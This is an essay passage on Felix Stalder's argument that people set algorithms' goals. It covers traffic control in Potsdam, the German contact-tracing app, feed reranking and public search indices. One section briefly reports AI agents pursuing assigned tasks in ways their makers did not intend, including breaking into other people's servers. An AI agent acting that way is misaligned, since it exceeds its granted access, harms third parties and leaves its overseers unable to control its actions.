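All of this assumes that people set the goals. Stalder has, if anything, become firmer about this. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Öffentlichkeit* ("Artificial intelligence and the public sphere"), published in the online magazine *Geschichte der Gegenwart* on 6 September 2026, examines how AI-generated images influence public debate. According to the magazine's introduction, AI is not taking over the public sphere. AI is not autonomous and will not become so, but people use it to shape debate in their own interests. In 2017 Stalder had said only that such comprehensive autonomy did not exist. The newer claim is also a prediction, so it needs a reason why future systems will not be autonomous either.

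Stalder gives a more nuanced account of how goals get into technology in a January 2025 interview, which Sudmann (2026) published as *Generative Systems and the Politics of Knowledge*. He says that technology and society shape each other inseparably, and that AI developers work with assumptions, often little more than folk theories, about how society works and what its objectives should be. This is more believable than the picture of a client who deliberately fixes point B. Parts of a programme may come from habits that nobody consciously chose.

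The sociologist Dirk Baecker takes a very different view. *KI, Digitalisierung und Gesellschaft* (2026), a taz review of his new book, sums up his position as the claim that AIs are social actors. In *Digitalisierung*, Baecker (2026) argues that humans are not the only intelligence on the planet and that computers are intelligent in their own way. He prefers the term "alien" intelligence because machine-learning models learn in a way that matches no known form of intelligence.

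Baecker thinks that comparing computers with human intelligence was misleading for a long time. The Turing test checks whether people can mistake a machine for a human. He would replace it with a "Durkheim test", named after the sociologist Émile Durkheim, which checks whether a machine can fit cooperatively into social systems, including interaction with people. Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot ELIZA took part in conversation only by answering every statement with a question.

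A machine that passed this test would participate in society, but it would not necessarily choose its own goals. A junior clerk participates in an office and still carries out other people's instructions. Baecker distinguishes the apparatus, which only calculates, from the medium, which connects the calculation with a subject and an intended use. He and Stalder may therefore disagree more about where to look for causes than about machines. Stalder looks for the people who set A and B. Baecker works in the tradition of Niklas Luhmann's systems theory, and a sociologist in that tradition would expect many results to come from the interplay of people, machines and organisations without anyone having set them.

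When Stalder says that there is no autonomous technology, he may mean that people set a system's goals and are responsible for them. Readers could also take him to mean that a system does only what those people intended. His argument depends only on the first claim. The second has become harder to defend since 2026, when AI agents pursued the tasks people had set them in ways their makers did not intend, as Anthropic described that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

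Stalder's criticism of proxies already suggests a gap between the goals people give a system and what they want. A platform's operators may rank by clicks, for example, when they want something else. The gap is wider with agents. In 2017 Stalder could describe machine learning as a search between points that somebody had already defined exactly, but a user who gives an agent a task in one ordinary sentence defines very little exactly. The agent works out the intermediate steps, often without anyone having approved them.

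In *#Verantwortungslücke 7* ("Responsibility gap 7"), the Swiss journalist Matthias Zehnder (2026) accuses the big AI companies of distancing themselves from their machines by ascribing consciousness or even a will to them, while claiming to know nothing when their agents break into other people's servers. Stalder described a similar strategic manoeuvre in 2017. Zehnder also complains that so many parties are involved that responsibility crumbles into thousands of fragments. One company may train a model, another may build a product with it, and a user may then type in a task, each setting part of the goal. Apple could answer on its own for Siri's refusal, but anyone who wants to hold somebody responsible for an agent's actions may first have to work out who set which part.

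## Algorithms for collective action and democratic control

Stalder tells critics to begin with the goal, and his own is an alternative to the neoliberal programme, which he writes would have to open up new fields of cooperation and collective action. He thinks the technical conditions are good, because it has never been so easy to find patterns in what large numbers of people do. The same data could make people aware that they are already part of collective dynamics, and they could then act on that knowledge together. In Berlin, Stalder said he was looking for options that affect the collective "as an entity, rather than an aggregate".

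Stalder explains the difference with two examples. One is "popular times", a Google feature that shows how busy a shop or public place usually is. Shortly before he wrote the essay, Google began adding live figures, even for the Stadthallenbad, a swimming pool in Vienna. Users learn something about a group, but Stalder objects that they are given this knowledge only so that they can avoid the group. In his view, the design treats other people as a nuisance and unplanned contact as an obstacle to personal efficiency.

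This criticism is a little unfair to Google. Swimmers who come at eight instead of six also leave more room for those who still come at six, and in 2020 avoiding crowds became a civic duty. The stronger complaint is that the chart only lets swimmers adjust to one another individually. They cannot use it to decide anything together, such as longer opening hours.

His other example is a proposal to combine weather data, traffic data and biomedical data from people's own tracking devices, so that a city could regulate traffic before fine dust exceeds the limits. He complains that authorities at the time waited until the air had been bad for some time and then reacted so slowly that the weather had already solved the problem.

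The body sensors are the weakest part of this proposal. People who wear fitness bracelets are not a representative sample of everyone who breathes the air, and a city would be collecting health data from its residents. Stalder does not return here to his warning that anonymising data does little to protect people.

### Two roads and the need for a decision

A textbook example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou shows precisely how acting together differs from adjusting one by one, a difference Stalder does not model. Drivers can take either of two roads into town. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a share x of all drivers use it, so it takes six minutes if a tenth of them do and an hour if they all do.

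A driver who chooses alone has no reason to take the wide road, because the narrow one is never slower. So everyone takes the narrow road and everyone needs an hour. The average for all drivers is:

Average time = x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1

This is lowest when x is one half, where the average is 0.75 hours, or 45 minutes.

To split evenly between the two roads, the drivers need a rule that they all follow. Better information, such as live travel times for both roads, would not be enough. Under an even split, anyone on the wide road could save about half an hour by switching, so the drivers would still end up with trips of an hour each.

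Under such a rule nobody is worse off than before, but half the drivers still need an hour, twice as long as the rest. Somebody must decide which drivers those are. If drivers with odd and even number plates swap roads every day, everyone averages 45 minutes over time. A toll, the kind of remedy Pigou favoured, would leave the narrow road to those who can most easily pay. The town could also reserve it for residents and send commuters the long way round. The average is the same under each rule if the traffic is split evenly, so the town cannot choose between them by comparing averages.

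Stalder therefore insists that, to be legitimate, a system like the one for fine dust must be part of other collective decisions, such as public consultations or votes, so that what it does matches the interests of the people affected. Otherwise, he warns, it would allow new forms of authoritarianism and paternalism. He was writing just after the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election, which he thought had badly damaged the neoliberal programme. He did not want critics of that programme to strengthen the authoritarian tendencies that were already growing.

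Stalder leaves open how binding the public's answer should be. In his English talk he spoke of "votes", but the printed essay uses *Volksbefragungen*, which usually means non-binding polls of citizens. Drivers sent to the slow road might reasonably expect a binding vote.

### Potsdam had already tried it

Stalder writes that he knows of no algorithmic models, apart from those used to fight global infectious diseases, that connect people's awareness of being a collective with ways to act as one. Yet much of his fine-dust proposal already existed. Potsdam, near Berlin, had introduced pollution-based traffic control in spring 2012, according to Siemens' *Green light for clean air* (2013).

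The mayor, Jann Jakobs, explained the city's traffic control system to residents in Landeshauptstadt Potsdam's *Vorreiter für eine fortschrittliche Verkehrssteuerung*. The control centre combined data on traffic, air pollution and weather. When traffic was heavy and pollution was rising, it changed the traffic lights so that fewer cars entered the city and those inside moved more smoothly. It did this before pollution reached the critical level, as Stalder would later suggest, though it used no body sensors. Jakobs promised commuters that their journeys would take no longer, since they would wait as long as before, but in an uninhabited part of the city.

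There were earlier cases than Potsdam. Diegmann, Wursthorn and colleagues, in *Dynamisches umweltsensitives Verkehrsmanagement* (2018), describe a system in Wittenberg that had been diverting lorries since 2007 on days with high levels of fine dust. About 60 per cent of the drivers complied. On motorways around Graz in Austria, the operator had been lowering the speed limit since December 2008 whenever a forecast for the next half hour passed a threshold.

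The results in Potsdam were modest. Siemens, whose technology the city used, said the air had noticeably improved. Diegmann and colleagues tried to separate the system's effect from other changes since 2010. In Behlertstraße, one of the two worst streets, the control centre switched to the special programme 1,170 times in 2013 and 2014, for about a fifth of all hours. Traffic there was stop-and-go 4.2 per cent of the time in 2010, 0.9 per cent in 2013 and 1.6 per cent in 2014.

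| Reduction in annual average due to smoother traffic | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Behlertstraße, nitrogen dioxide | 4.3% | 1.6% |
| Behlertstraße, fine dust (PM10) | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Zeppelinstraße, nitrogen dioxide | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Zeppelinstraße, fine dust (PM10) | 0.2% | 0.3% |

These figures come from a simulation that held the weather and background pollution constant. The total drop in nitrogen dioxide in Behlertstraße was much larger, at 11.1 and 14.9 per cent, but Diegmann and colleagues attributed most of it to fewer vehicles and fewer lorries. Potsdam had few alternative routes, so the lights mainly moved traffic to other times of day.

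The traffic lights also moved some of the pollution elsewhere. The minutes of a council committee, Landeshauptstadt Potsdam's *Ergebnisse Evaluierung der umweltabhängigen Verkehrssteuerung* (2013), record that one member asked about the neighbouring municipalities, which the evaluation had left out. An official answered that as many cars were driving in and out of the city as before, so the pollution was shifting. Another member concluded that the lights had brought no relief and asked for regular reports on how the city was involving its neighbours. The committee only took note of the interim results.

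Potsdam's elected councillors could question the system in public, whereas drivers could not have done the same with Admiral's score. But commuters from the surrounding villages, who did much of the waiting, had no vote in Potsdam. A consultation limited to the city would have included the people who gained cleaner air but left out many of those whose journeys took longer. Stalder wants the "affected collective" to have its say, but somebody first has to decide who belongs to it.

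Stalder underestimated what cities were already doing with the technology, but he was right that the political part was missing. Potsdam treated drivers as traffic to be managed. Drivers could read on roadside signs that pollution was high and the special programme was running, but they had no way to make decisions together. One could defend his claim that no such models existed on those grounds, but by that standard his own proposal would not qualify either until someone added the consultation.

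### The epidemic exception

On 16 June 2020, three and a half years after the Berlin talk, the German federal government released the Corona-Warn-App, a large system of the one kind that Stalder had excepted. Nearby phones exchanged temporary random codes by Bluetooth. Users who tested positive could send their codes to a central server, and every other phone downloaded the list and checked it against the codes it had received. Ellmann, Maryschok and colleagues (2022) stress in *The German COVID-19 Digital Contact Tracing App* that this check took place only on the phone and that the app never recorded where anyone was.

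The Corona-Warn-App is a clear case of people depending on one another, because it only detected a contact if both people used it. If a tenth of the population took part, it covered a tenth of a tenth of contacts, or 1 per cent, and if half did, it covered 25 per cent. Doubling the number of users therefore quadrupled the coverage. Sharing a positive result helped only other people. Between September 2020 and August 2021, users shared 61 per cent of the 796,449 positive results verified through the app, according to figures in the Bundesregierung's *Digitale Kontaktnachverfolgung mit der Corona-Warn-App des Bundes*.

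The app's actual coverage was low. It had 40 million downloads, and if about 60 per cent of these were in active use, as Ellmann and colleagues assumed, roughly 29 per cent of the population took part. That covers about 8 per cent of contacts, or 5 per cent after accounting for people who did not share their results. The researchers nevertheless estimated that by April 2022 the app had prevented 1.41 million infections and 7,200 deaths, at a cost of more than 130 million euros for development and operation.

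The estimate of infections equals about 6.5 per cent of recorded cases, which is plausible, but it comes from a model and not from comparing people with and without the app. One constant in the model covers everything from slow tests to people who ignored their warnings. Its best value was 0.87, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.38. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* reports similar results for the British app, with an estimated 9,600 deaths averted in its first year and a plausible range from 4,600 to 13,000. It is fairly safe to say that these apps saved lives, but the number is much less certain.

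SAP and T-Systems built the German app for the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, and published all its source code. Nobody voted on the app, and the government relied on users' consent instead of passing a special law. But a public dispute changed the design. The government had first backed a central server that would match the contacts, then dropped it in April 2020 after researchers and digital rights groups protested and Apple refused to loosen the iPhone's restrictions for the central version. Citizens who cared about privacy got the app they wanted partly because Apple had the power to refuse. Stalder had worried about this kind of dependence on a few providers when he discussed self-driving cars.

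The app meets his description only in part. It helped people protect one another, and unlike commuters at a red light in Potsdam, they could refuse to take part. But each user received a private warning and dealt with it alone. Users also had no part in the government's decision to put the app into hibernation on 1 June 2023, after 48 million downloads and nine million warnings according to the CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Bilanz der Corona-Warn-App des Bundes*.

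### Ranking for a public purpose

A public institution with a democratic mandate may still struggle to turn it into software. In early 2016, months before Stalder's talk, Nikolaus Poechhacker joined a German public broadcaster's project to build a video website with a recommender system. *Democratic Algorithms* (Poechhacker, 2024) describes the resulting conflict with German public broadcasters' legal duty to offer a broad range of political, social and cultural information. Recommender systems usually pick items similar to those a person has already watched, so someone who has seen three crime dramas gets a fourth, when the broadcaster's duty might call for a documentary about local politics.

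Poechhacker found that the people involved were dealing with three versions of the algorithm, which were difficult to reconcile. For the engineers it was a known technique for a general problem, for the organisation it had to fit existing departments and routines, and for those concerned with the mandate it was a legal and political matter. Poechhacker took part in the project himself, and his account covers only one broadcaster. It does show that following Stalder's advice to "start from the programme" leaves much to be decided, since a law can require diversity without specifying whether a crime drama set in Saxony counts towards it.

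Changing a ranking can also change how people feel about one another. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi, Martin Saveski and colleagues published *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, a field experiment on the platform X. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, 1,256 users agreed to let a browser extension reorder their feeds for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party's supporters, and the extension moved these posts down for some participants and up for others. Compared with control groups, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

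A two-point change is small and may not last, but the experiment is good evidence for Stalder's view that the goal matters more than the tool. The same software calmed people or angered them depending on how the researchers set it. It also worked without X's cooperation, so people other than a platform's owner can change a ranking. Still, the researchers chose the goal. Participants consented to the experiment, but they did not decide together how much hostility a political debate should contain.

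### Whether a collective has one goal

*Can an Algorithm be Agonistic?* (Crawford, 2016) draws on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who sees conflict as a permanent part of democracy. For Mouffe, politics means choosing between options that cannot be reconciled, and every consensus is a temporary result of power that excludes somebody. The paper predates Stalder's essay and does not discuss him, but its argument raises a problem for anyone who wants an algorithm to serve a collective, because members who want incompatible things may have no common goal to optimise.

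Her most troubling example is a group that was highly aware of itself and did act together. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, users of the discussion site Reddit searched photographs for suspects. Hundreds voted up the theory that one of them was Sunil Tripathi, a missing student, and within an hour news media were naming him. He had nothing to do with the attack. Many users objected, but the voting system pushed the theory to the top and made a heated dispute look like agreement.

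Consultation answers part of this objection. Mouffe's argument leaves room for collective decisions, and a city with dirty air has to decide how to set its traffic lights. A vote at least lets the losing side speak and makes clear that the rule could have been different. The printed essay is vulnerable where Stalder expects consultation to make decisions match the interests of the collective's members, as if those interests would agree. He came closer to Crawford at the end of his talk, where he called for ways of "negotiating the goals of this action democratically", since people negotiate when they want different things.

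A single consultation is not enough, though, because people change their minds and new people move in. Online votes can also be manipulated. Crawford recalls *Time* magazine's 2009 poll on the world's most influential people, which users of the forum 4chan rigged so thoroughly that the forum's founder won and the initials of the top 21 names spelled out a message. A city that consulted its residents this way would have to defend the voting algorithm against manipulation as well.

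Crawford suggests that platforms copy Wikipedia's history and talk pages, where readers can see how an article changed and what people argued about, even after someone has deleted the text. For a traffic system, this would mean publishing the rule, the objections and the officials' answers, and giving opponents a regular chance to reopen the matter. Potsdam's committee minutes provide a little of this, since anyone can still read who asked about the neighbouring villages and what the official replied.

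### The commons as another answer

Stalder himself also uses Wikipedia as an example of something better, but not in this essay. The essay's argument never mentions the commons, meaning resources that people produce and govern together under their own rules. The word appears only in the author note, among his research interests. The idea comes from *Kultur der Digitalität*, where Stalder contrasts the commons with what he calls post-democracy.

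Stalder uses "post-democracy" to mean that people can, and often must, take part in more and more, while the important decisions move beyond their reach. In the preface to the English edition, he names Facebook and Google as the purest cases. In *Politics of Data*, the unedited notes of a talk, he gives the example of privacy on Facebook, where developers build social norms into the service and users have no direct say. In a commons, people gain more say in collective decisions as well as more ways to take part. He points to free software as well as Wikipedia, and he took hope from the city governments of Barcelona and Madrid, which wanted to bring digital infrastructure back under its users' control.

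This goes further than the essay. The members of a commons run the system themselves, whereas people who answer a consultation comment on a system that others run. Members can also live with disagreement more easily, because programmers who dislike a free software project's direction may copy the code and start their own version.

Search is a good place to try this, since it was one of Stalder's two reasons for thinking that society needs algorithms. A search engine needs an index, which is a huge catalogue of what is on the web, and a ranking that puts the results in order. Few organisations can afford to build their own index. OpenWebSearch.eu, a consortium of European research institutions and computing centres, began work on a shared index in 2022 with EU funding and opened a pilot version in June 2025.

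Astrid Mager, one of the researchers who had examined the Austrian job centre's algorithm, argued for such an index in scilog's *Zwischen digitaler Macht und demokratischer Zukunft*, published in September 2026. She says many different search engines could be built on a public index, and finds it absurd that people use a single tool for shopping, academic texts and investigative research. A university could rank results for scholarship and a local newspaper could rank them for its region, without anyone having to decide which results are best for everyone.

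That is a better reply to Crawford than any consultation, but it does not remove every dispute. Whoever runs the index still decides which pages to collect, how often to update them and what to leave out, and a public index will not help much if people keep using Google out of habit. The approach also suits search much better than traffic, because different search engines can rank the same pages differently, while residents of Behlertstraße and the drivers who pass through it have to share one set of traffic lights.
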